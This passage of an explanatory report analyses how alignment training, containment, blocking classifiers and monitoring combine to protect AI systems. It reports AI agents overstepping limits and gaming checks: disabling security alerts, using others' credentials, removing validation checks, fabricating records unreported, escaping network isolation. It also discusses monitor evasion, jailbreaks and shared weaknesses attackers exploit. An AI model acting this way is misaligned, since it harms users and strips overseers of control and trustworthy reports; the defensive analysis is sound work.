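# Combining safety training and security controls for AI systems

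## Basic terms of AI safety and AI security

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. AI security is the work of protecting those systems from people who would attack, steal or subvert them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, practice both. They train a model to behave well, for instance to decline a request for help with a weapon, and they also limit and monitor what the model and its users do.

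A safety measure is meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, and a security measure is meant to protect a system against hostile or unauthorized action. The term "safeguard" covers both. Harm may come from misuse, where a person does damage with a model's help, or from misalignment, where the model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend or authorize. The same safeguard often helps against both. For example, a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment without internet access, limits what an agent can do, whether it is misaligned or an intruder has taken it over.

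Older industries assign safety and security to different professions. In aviation, safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security officials screen passengers and oversee cockpit door locks. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in AI research. A U.S. National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded work on defending them against adversaries, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a separate program on such defenses.

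### What each field protects, and from whom

Qi and colleagues describe safety as protecting the outside world from the AI system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Their examples of safety risks include self-driving cars that hit pedestrians, chatbots that produce toxic or misleading text, and the long-term concern that AI systems could escape human control. Security usually involves protecting confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could violate confidentiality by extracting private records from the training data, integrity by tampering with the data or manipulating the model into behavior its developers ruled out, and availability by flooding the service until ordinary users cannot reach it.

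Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws nearly the same distinction and adds a warning about alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what people want of it. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car may have a functional requirement to move into the proper lane before a turn. It also has a safety requirement not to force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared when it crosses a lane boundary. Meeting the functional requirement does not guarantee that the car meets the safety requirement. Alignment training is therefore a safety measure, but its success does not show that a system is safe.

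The two fields also assume different causes of trouble. Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, such as a badly specified goal or conditions that the training data did not cover. Security engineers assume an opponent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases the distinction entirely on intention and illustrates it with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number that anyone can compute from the text by a public rule. If noise garbles the text, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. But a forger can change the text and compute a new checksum. To detect forgery, the sender needs an authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

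Misuse of AI is both a safety and a security problem. The harm is a matter of safety because the eventual victim is a member of the public, but a determined misuser first has to defeat the model's guardrails, the training and filters that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues trace a dispute over jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its guardrails) to this overlap. Critics pointed out that the bomb-making advice from jailbroken models was naive and impractical, so it posed little actual danger. A security engineer would answer that the system is supposed to have a working guardrail, so getting past it counts as a failure regardless of what the model then produces. The critics had a fair point about the chatbots of the day, but it weakens as jailbroken models become able to explain more, which is the main reason Qi and colleagues give for studying the guardrail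 in its own right.

Some cases are hard to classify by intention. People may give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as they did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and the system misbehaves even though nobody involved was much of an adversary.

Authors disagree about whether safety includes security or security includes safety. Some researchers count attacks on AI systems as a safety issue, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* does the same for malicious use. Others treat safety as a part of security. The risk framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology lists them as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The terms are also confused outside AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) complained that both terms change meaning with context, which causes problems for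 people who protect critical infrastructure. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both.

In practice, work on safety can overlook security. According to Qi and colleagues, US medical device makers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. In a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on Meta's Llama models, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times. Whether safety or security is treated as the broader term does not change how safeguards work or combine, provided that someone has considered both accidents and attackers.

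### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The difference in assumed causes leads to a difference in how engineers measure success, and this one has a mathematical form. Let θ stand for everything the developer can choose: the model's weights (the learned numbers that constitute it) and the settings of its safeguards. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, meaning the harm done, when the system meets a case x. Safety work usually tries to make the average loss small over a distribution D of the cases that the system is likely to meet:

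minimize over θ: E[L(θ, x)], with x from D

Here E is the expected value, which is the average loss with each case weighted by its probability. Much alignment training has this form. Developers collect many requests that the model should decline and adjust the model's weights until it rarely complies.

In security work an adversary picks the case. Let A be the set of things the adversary is able to do. The developer then tries to make the largest achievable loss small:

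minimize over θ: the maximum over a in A of L(θ, a)

Game theorists call this a minimax problem. The standard example in machine learning is adversarial training, in which the developer searches at each step for the input on which the model performs worst and trains the model on it.

A guardrail can have a very low expected loss but a high maximum loss. Suppose a model declines dangerous requests except under one odd phrasing, which occurs by chance once in a million requests. The loss is 1 when the model complies and 0 when it declines. The expected loss is 0.000001, which is excellent for many purposes. But an attacker who learns the phrasing can use it every time, so the maximum loss is 1, the same as for a model with no guardrail.

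Each measure requires an input from the developer. The expected loss requires the distribution D, which past records estimate well only while the causes of failure stay roughly the same. This is usually true of accidents, apart from rare disasters. Attackers change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working, which is why Qi and colleagues consider probability estimates from historical data less useful against them. The worst-case loss requires A. If A contains everything anybody could conceivably do, almost every system gets the worst possible score and the measure no longer separates good designs from bad ones. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what that attacker can do, because a claim that a system is secure means little without one.

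The maximum also leaves out how hard the attacker had to work. In security research, a single successful attack largely discredits a defense, and by that standard the refusals and filters of 2024 failed, because researchers repeatedly got past them. Qi and colleagues nonetheless object to writing off these measures, which did reduce accidental harm, and propose grading a safeguard separately for cases with and without an adversary. That seems right, as long as the grade without an adversary is not used in place of the grade with one. The rate at which a model declines plainly worded dangerous requests is evidence of how well it handles careless and casual users, but very weak evidence of how well it handles a patient expert.

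### Four families of safeguard

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorts nearly all of them into 23 classes. Many concern boards, audits and disclosure. Most technical safeguards that act directly on a model or its use fall into six of these classes. To examine how safeguards combine, this report groups them into four families by what they act on.

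Alignment training changes a model's weights. It shapes what the model tends to do without outside intervention, including which requests it declines.

Containment and access control limit who may use a model and which files, networks and tools it can access while running. They restrict what the model or its user can do, but don't change how the model is inclined to behave.

A blocking classifier is a separate model that inspects each input to or output from the main model. It blocks any text it classifies as dangerous, whether or not the main model would have complied with the request.

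In monitoring with response, a system tracks a model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity as the model works, and raises alerts. An alert prevents nothing until a person or an automatic process acts on it, for example by halting the task or withdrawing access, so the speed of the response matters as much as the quality of the detection.

The families do not correspond exactly to safety and security. Alignment training is clearly a safety measure, and access control comes from security engineering. A blocking classifier is harder to place because it is meant to prevent harm to outsiders, but people routinely try to get around it.

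### How safety and security measures affect each other

Engineers considered how safety and security measures interact well before AI developers did. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) uses four relations: two measures can be independent, they can reinforce each other, one can be a precondition of the other, or they can conflict.

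A door is the textbook example of a conflict between safety and security. If it is locked, people may die behind it in a fire, and if it is unlocked, a burglar can walk in. Fire codes in the United States favor escape, requiring that occupants be able to leave without keys, tools or special knowledge. *Locked Doors*, from the American National Standards Institute, connects this rule with disasters such as the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 garment workers in New York. Design can remove some of these conflicts. *Reconciling Fire Safety and Security Requirements for Buildings* (1981) held that reasonable rules can resolve all of them, and in most buildings a door with a push bar does so, because it opens from the inside and stays locked from the outside. The conflict is harder to remove in aircraft. Karanikas (2018) mentions the locked cockpit door, which keeps out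 hijackers but would also keep out a crew member with good reason to enter.

The same door can illustrate the other relations. Its lock and a ceiling sprinkler are independent, since changing one does not affect the other. A steel door is an example of reinforcement, because steel resists both flames and crowbars. If the lock releases automatically when the fire alarm sounds, the occupants' safety has a security precondition, which is that nobody has tampered with the release.

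AI systems offer a case of each:

- Independence: encrypting stored chat logs against thieves makes a model's medical answers neither more nor less accurate.
- Reinforcement: giving an agent access only to the files that its task requires limits the damage from its own blunders and from an intruder who takes control of it.
- Precondition: training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public only while the weights stay away from people who could retrain it to comply.
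- Conflict: adversarial training makes a model more resistant to hostile inputs, often at the price of lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

When one depends on the other, safety usually depends on security, as in the third example. Lin and colleagues point out that a safety flaw can also weaken security, because a model that is poorly aligned in the sense of trusting its inputs too readily is easier for an attacker to manipulate. Conflicts can arise between two safety measures, as when training that improves a model's visible behavior makes its reasoning less informative to a monitor.

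The four relations provide a vocabulary but not yet much of a method. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared fourteen formal techniques for analyzing safety and security together. None had introduced a construct specifically for interactions between the two, or a metric for those interactions. The paper, which credits the list of relations to a later survey by Kriaa and colleagues, also distinguishes two meanings of independence. In the list above, independence means that neither measure affects the other. Statistical independence means that the probabilities of failures satisfy P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and two events can satisfy this equation even when they are related by reinforcement.

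### Defense in depth

Defense in depth is the use of several safeguards against the same harm, so that the harm can occur only if more than one of them fails. Each safeguard is called a layer. Safety and security professionals both rely on this idea, and *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* uses it as the shared principle for settling their disagreements.

The logic is easiest to see in a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers developed in the early 1960s to show how small failures combine into a large one. Security analysts adapted it in the 1990s as the attack tree, part of a long exchange of methods between the two fields that *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) reviews. A failure passes up the tree through an AND gate only if every branch below the gate fails, and through an OR gate if at least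 one does. Layers of protection belong under an AND gate. For example, if a chat service has both refusal training and a classifier that blocks dangerous outputs, a dangerous answer reaches the user only when the model complies and the classifier misses it.

Fault trees and attack trees both place alternative routes to the same harm under an OR gate, but Kolb and colleagues explain that they calculate the result differently. A fault tree adds the probabilities of the routes and subtracts the overlap, because an accident can happen by any of them. An attack tree takes only the largest value, because an attacker chooses the route. These calculations reflect the expected-loss and worst-case views, respectively. Defense in depth is also compatible with the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link, because the saying applies to alternative routes, not to layers along one route.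 For example, a thief who copies the chat model's weights can run the model on another machine without the classifier and retrain it to remove the refusals, so adding a third layer to the chat service would not protect against this route.

The best-known picture of defense in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason described in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Each slice is a defense, and its holes are weaknesses that open, close and move. A hole in one slice does no harm by itself, because the next slice usually covers it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people working directly with the system, such as an operator who dismisses a genuine alert. Latent conditions are older decisions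 by designers and managers that can go unnoticed for years. At an AI developer, an example might be a logging system that never recorded one class of agent actions.

Reason's Swiss cheese model has two limits when applied to AI. First, holes in different layers may line up because they have a common cause. Two classifiers trained on the same examples, for instance, may miss the same requests, so the second adds less protection than it appears to. Second, Reason was explaining accidents, in which the holes line up by chance, whereas an attacker searches for holes that line up and can keep trying after each failure. The rate at which dangerous requests get through in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how long the layers will hold against a determined attacker.

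## Assigning a job to each safeguard

A safeguard that works well against one threat may do nothing about another, so it is better to start from the threat than from a list of available safeguards. A designer who starts from the list can end up with several safeguards against one threat and none against another. Starting from the threat means that, before choosing any safeguard, the designer writes down the harm to prevent, the actor who would cause it, and the stage of the model's life at which it could happen.

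### Harm, actor and stage

The description of a harm needs to include its size as well as its kind, because the size determines how much protection is justified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced models, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An agent that deletes a customer's database does far less harm than that, but someone still has to plan for it.

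Which safeguards will work depends most on who, if anyone, intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks on this basis in setting out Google DeepMind's plan for models that match the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the model is, and in a mistake there is no adversary. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper sets aside structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations and AI systems without any one of them being at fault. Real cases can combine these risks. If a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights, for instance, the paper recommends using the safeguards against both misuse and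 misalignment.

Developers usually train and test a model, then let their employees use it, and then release it. The model's stage in this process determines who can access it and what it can reach.

One threat is that a stranger with basic training in biology uses a public chat service to get help making a known pathogen. This calls for refusal training, blocking classifiers and account checks. Another is that a model still in training gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers, which calls for network isolation. Swapping the safeguards would do almost nothing against either threat, because network isolation around the training cluster does not stop a public service from answering questions, and account checks are irrelevant to a model with no outside users.

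### Four threats and four families of safeguard

The table below shows how the four families of safeguard apply to four threats. Theft of the weights has its own row because it bypasses the safeguards around the model.

| Threat | Alignment training | Containment and access control | Blocking classifier | Monitoring with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Does nothing once a jailbreak works, or when the request looks innocent. | Restricts risky capabilities to vetted users. Does nothing if a vetted user turns hostile. | Stops a dangerous answer even when the model complies. Does nothing about material that it does not recognize. | Reveals repeated attempts, so that staff can close the account. Comes too late if one answer was enough. |
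| Misaligned model | Removes the cause of the harm. May do nothing in situations unlike those in training. | Keeps the model away from valuable targets. Does nothing about harm within the access that the task requires. | Stops openly dangerous text. Does nothing about a subtle flaw in ordinary-looking code. | Catches bad actions or stated intentions. Does nothing if the model hides them or nobody responds in time. |
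| Thief of the weights | Does almost nothing, because the thief can retrain the model to comply. | Limits who can reach and copy the weights. Does nothing after the theft. | Does nothing, because the thief runs the model without it. | Flags unusual access while staff can still stop the copying. Does nothing once the copy is gone. |
| Honest accident | Teaches the model to ask before irreversible steps. Does nothing if the model does not realize that a step is risky. | Limits the damage, for instance by making files read-only. Does nothing about errors in files that the model may change. | Usually does nothing, because a mistake seldom contains forbidden content. | Shows that something went wrong, so that staff can reverse it. Does nothing if the damage is immediate and permanent. |

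Outsiders can gain a model's capabilities even if its weights are protected from theft. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how they can train a second model on the first one's outputs without authorization. The second model can acquire dangerous capabilities without the first one's safeguards. A classifier is useful here because it can help detect attempts to harvest outputs.

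Preventing accidents requires different measures. Shah and colleagues recommend making models more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking the safety of actions automatically and releasing models in stages. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. This is plausible for catastrophes, but it provides little information about smaller accidents such as the deleted database.

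### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. This requires overseers who can tell good outputs from bad ones, which becomes difficult when the model is more capable than they are. They therefore propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The developers train the model on the resulting judgments. They also search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and add these to the training.

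For the second line of defense, the developer assumes that this training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has legitimate access and may abuse it. The developer applies the measures companies use against such employees: narrow permissions, logs, audits and detection of unusual activity. Shah and colleagues think permissions can be narrower for models than for staff, because a model will probably do more specialized work. A cheap monitor checks all outputs and passes the most suspicious to a more capable and expensive one.

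Assuming failure also changes how the developer tests the second line. A test team prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage, then measures how often it succeeds. Testing with a well-behaved model would reveal much less, because a monitor with nothing to catch raises no alarms whether or not it works. The assumption also keeps the developer from arguing in a circle, accepting a weak sandbox because the model seems aligned and doubtful alignment because there is a sandbox, without having shown that either safeguard works.

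The two lines of defense are not fully independent. If the monitors are themselves AI models, they may be misaligned too, and Shah and colleagues warn that such a monitor could deliberately fail to report what it detects. They describe their plan as a research agenda with many open problems, so it shows what Google DeepMind intended to build, not how well it works. In 2025 they still thought it appropriate to argue that current models could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but they expected that argument to stop applying soon. After that, the case for safety has to depend on the two lines of defense.

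### OpenAI's three stages

Google DeepMind's scheme assigns safeguards mainly by actor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) assigns them by stage as well. The company organizes its protections around four layers and shifts its reliance among sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how far to trust the models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Since its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI has held that frontier models should train without live internet access.

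In internal deployment, OpenAI employees use the model for practical work. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports that the model may then have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and watches particularly for models that get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. Alignment and system-level controls matter still more in external deployment, when people and organizations outside the company get access.

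A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The reviewers decide whether the model and its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

### Wider access and the cost of an alignment error

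OpenAI's order makes practical sense. A model in training can practice on copies of software, so isolation interferes relatively little with its training. A model that repairs live software needs real access, and each permission the developer grants allows actions that containment would otherwise prevent, so the developer has to rely more on alignment.

This explains why a developer comes to rely on alignment, but it does not show that the model's alignment has become good enough. Wider access also raises the cost of each alignment error. Let p be the probability that the model attempts something harmful during a task, m the share of attempts that the other safeguards miss, and H the average harm done by an attempt that they miss. The expected harm per task is then:

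R = p × m × H

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards around a sandboxed model miss 1% of harmful attempts and that each missed attempt does 1 unit of harm. After deployment, they miss 20%, and each missed attempt does 50 units of harm. The expected harm per attempt has risen from 0.01 to 10 units, so the model must make attempts a thousandth as often to keep the expected harm per task at its old level. Keeping total expected harm at its old level would require an even larger reduction, because a deployed model performs many more tasks.

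It is hard to confirm that p has fallen so far. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that blocking safeguards limit what researchers can learn about how a model would act without them. For instance, if a model has never had access to customer data, researchers have little direct evidence of how it would treat that data. The research stage therefore provides only weak evidence that a model is as aligned as later stages need it to be.

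More encouragingly, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to measure) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the tests are useful for comparing models. But the better of two models may still be too risky for the access its developer plans to give it.

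The argument for shifting reliance to alignment holds only if the evidence of alignment improves at least as fast as the potential harm grows. A developer can make this easier by widening access in small steps, such as letting an agent propose changes to live software before it can make them. Reviews between steps can enforce this condition if the reviewers have the power to refuse wider access. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

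### Capability thresholds

Stages depend on what a developer decides to do with a model, while capability thresholds depend on what the model can do. A developer that adopts capability thresholds commits in advance to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tracks these levels in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, when the model has no outside users but could still escape or be stolen. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself,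 the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI applied the Critical level before it was sure that a model had reached it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on August 7, 2026, the company announced that it was pausing internal work on a model called Astra until the work met stricter security controls, because evaluations indicated that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Under its governance framework, the company also treats a threshold as crossed when evaluators cannot rule it out. This is sensible because a test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do, and better tools or prompts may bring out more.

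The OpenAI governance framework also divides the main risks into three tiers. At the second tier for loss of control, a model can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Reaching this tier therefore calls for extra protection and also means that the developer has lost part of a safeguard it may have been counting on. The developer must then assign that job to another safeguard. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so their boundaries may change.

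Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds similarly. As Shah and colleagues describe the approach, the developer defines the capability levels at which misuse could occur and links each one to a measurable score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches a level, the developer adds security for the weights and safeguards on deployment. To leave time to prepare, the developer also forecasts when a model will reach the next level. Some developers also commit to halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists these commitments.

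These thresholds are mostly a developer's own promises, and competition can weaken them. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Common thresholds would reduce this pressure. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from InfoCom, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass set capability limits. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. For the first limit, they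 would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

The difficulty is measurement. OpenAI favors using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without reaching a limit based mainly on perplexity.

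### A coding agent at three stages

Suppose a developer is building an agent to fix bugs in a Git repository, which stores source code and its history. The developer wants to prevent the agent from damaging or leaking anything while it works.

In the research stage, the main safeguard is containment. The agent works on a copy of a repository inside a sandbox with no internet access. Containment is failing if anything crosses the boundary, such as when the agent reaches an outside server or exchanges messages with agents it should be isolated from. IT之家 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access despite network isolation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An attempt that the sandbox blocks also deserves investigation, because it is evidence of a problem with the agent's alignment even though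 containment worked.

The developer's own programmers then start using the agent on the live repository, where it may need internal documents and access to the developer's servers. Full isolation would make it useless for this work, and the evidence for its alignment still comes largely from tests. Monitoring is arguably the main safeguard at this stage, because the developer controls the machines, can record what the agent does, and can reverse most bad changes to the code before customers receive them.

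At this stage, an absence of alerts may be a danger sign, because a disabled monitor can look much like a well-behaved agent. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. The developer can check that the monitor works by staging harmful actions to see whether alerts arrive, and by investigating every problem that an employee noticed before the monitor flagged it.

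After release, customers run the agent on their own computers. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on one such agent, Codex. In a Git repository, Codex can edit the source code but cannot directly change certain protected directories, including one that holds its own settings. Its commands have no network access, but they can read most files the user can read, because compilers and other tools depend on files outside the repository. Some of the files they can read may contain secret keys to online services. Blocking the network stops the agent from uploading these keys directly, but also from downloading software a project needs, so some customers will grant more access.

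Even within the default limits, the agent could plant malicious code that later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to make the model use its access as the user intends, so alignment is the main safeguard at this stage. Alignment fails when the agent stays within its permissions but does things the user would not have approved. OpenAI used other AI agents to search for such behavior, and they found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A customer might see only a finished task and a positive summary, so the developer has to compare what the agent reported with what it did.

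## How much protection several safeguards give together

In the formula for expected harm per task, m is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards around the model miss. With several safeguards, m depends on how often each one fails and how often they fail together. A developer can estimate each safeguard's failure rate by testing it alone. How often they fail together is harder to determine, and with many safeguards it can change m by several orders of magnitude.

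### Two layers

Suppose a harmful attempt has to get past two layers with miss rates p1 and p2. If the layers fail independently, the combined miss rate is the product:

P(both miss) = p1 × p2

If a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and a blocking classifier misses 5% of the resulting answers, one dangerous request in 200 gets a dangerous answer (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). Each additional layer multiplies this rate by its own miss rate.

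This works only if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more likely. Otherwise the formula needs a correction. Let X1 equal 1 when the first layer misses an attempt and 0 when it stops it, and define X2 the same way for the second layer. The product X1·X2 equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the combined miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

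P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If ρ is 0.3 in the example, the second term is about 0.020 and the total is about 0.025, or one request in 40. That is five times the figure for independent layers. The classifier misses 5% of dangerous answers overall, but about 25% of the ones that matter, which are those the model actually gives.

Safeguards that don't interact can still tend to fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this older result about software to AI systems that write, defend and test code. Suppose a tenth of dangerous requests are in a language that two classifiers handle badly. Each classifier misses 55% of these requests and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. Even if the classifiers fail independently within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of dangerous requests.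 Multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 1%.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that classifiers trained on English miss Hindi, and that if an input classifier cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier cannot either. Multiplying miss rates measured in English therefore does not give a valid combined miss rate for an Indian deployment.

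Multiplying the layers' miss rates also gives a misleading result when a layer cannot detect the attack. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented detection rates. For hostile instructions that a user types directly, the model, an input classifier and an output classifier miss 40%, 30% and 50%, so 6% get through all three. When the instructions are hidden in a document that the system retrieves, they never pass through the input classifier. The model alone lets 80% through, adding the input classifier reduces this only to 76%, and adding the output classifier reduces it to 42%. A request for a document that the user has no right to see passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents stops it. A developer should therefore calculate a separate combined miss rate for each threat, leaving out of the calculation any layer that does not help against that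 threat.

### Common-cause failure

With more than two layers, pairwise correlations are no longer enough to calculate the combined miss rate, and reliability engineers often use a simpler model of common-cause failures. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines these as failures of two or more items within a specified time because of a single shared cause. For example, a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks can all fail together if they run on one power supply.

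The nuclear industry led the work on common cause failures because these failures can cancel the benefit of backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modeling them to 1975. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues published a multivolume manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, in 1989.

The most basic model is the beta-factor model. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause and the rest to causes of its own, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. It also assumes that all the components fail whenever the common cause occurs. For n layers with the same miss rate p, the combined miss rate is then approximately:

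P(all miss) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a common cause makes every layer fail, and the second is the chance that they all fail independently. The table gives results for layers that each miss a tenth of harmful attempts.

| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | A tenth of failures shared (β = 0.1) | All failures shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
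| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the two extremes for ten layers to show how much protection depends on correlation. In the middle column, where the layers share only a tenth of their failures, ten layers let through about 1% of harmful attempts. That is a hundred million times the figure for independent layers, and the same as for a single safeguard with a miss rate of 0.01.

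Adding layers reduces only the second term, which is already small after three layers. To get the combined miss rate below 1%, the developer has to reduce β or improve the individual layers. With three layers, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the combined miss rate from about 0.011 to 0.006. Adding seven more layers instead would lower it only to 0.010.

The model is crude, because a real common cause may disable only three layers out of ten, and the β of 0.1 is assumed rather than measured on AI safeguards. But it does show that a small fraction of shared failures is enough to make the product of the layers' miss rates meaningless. Testing cannot easily rule out a fraction that small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates.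 To be 95% confident that a set of layers misses no more than one attempt in ten billion, a developer would have to make about 30 billion attempts with no successes.

### Why attackers do better than the average

A measured correlation is an average over the attempts the testers made, and an attacker can make different ones. In the language example, the two classifiers together missed 3.25% of requests, but someone who writes only in the badly handled language gets past both about 30% of the time. If tries are independent, at least one of five succeeds with a probability of 83%, compared with 15% for someone whose requests follow the average mix of languages.

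The 1% floor in the beta-factor model likewise assumes that the common cause occurs by chance in one attempt in a hundred. The combined miss rate is 100% for an attacker who has found a type of request that all ten layers fail to recognize.

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state that has secret ways of breaking into the underlying software. One very strong layer protects better against such an attacker than many ordinary ones.

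Still, the attacker has to find the shared weakness first, and layers that report what they block can make that search harder. If an account is suspended after a few blocked requests, its owner cannot run the thousands of experiments that a search might take. This protection disappears if the attacker can search elsewhere, for instance on a stolen copy of the model or on a public classifier similar to the one in use.

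### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

How much AI safeguards' weaknesses overlap depends partly on how the safeguards work. Dung and Mai chose seven influential alignment techniques and seven general conditions that might defeat them, then judged from the research literature whether each condition would undermine each technique.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's judgments, based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

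The other four are less established. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering locates and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI assistants, and a new model learns from the combined result.

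The conditions that might defeat them are:

- Cost: developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance.
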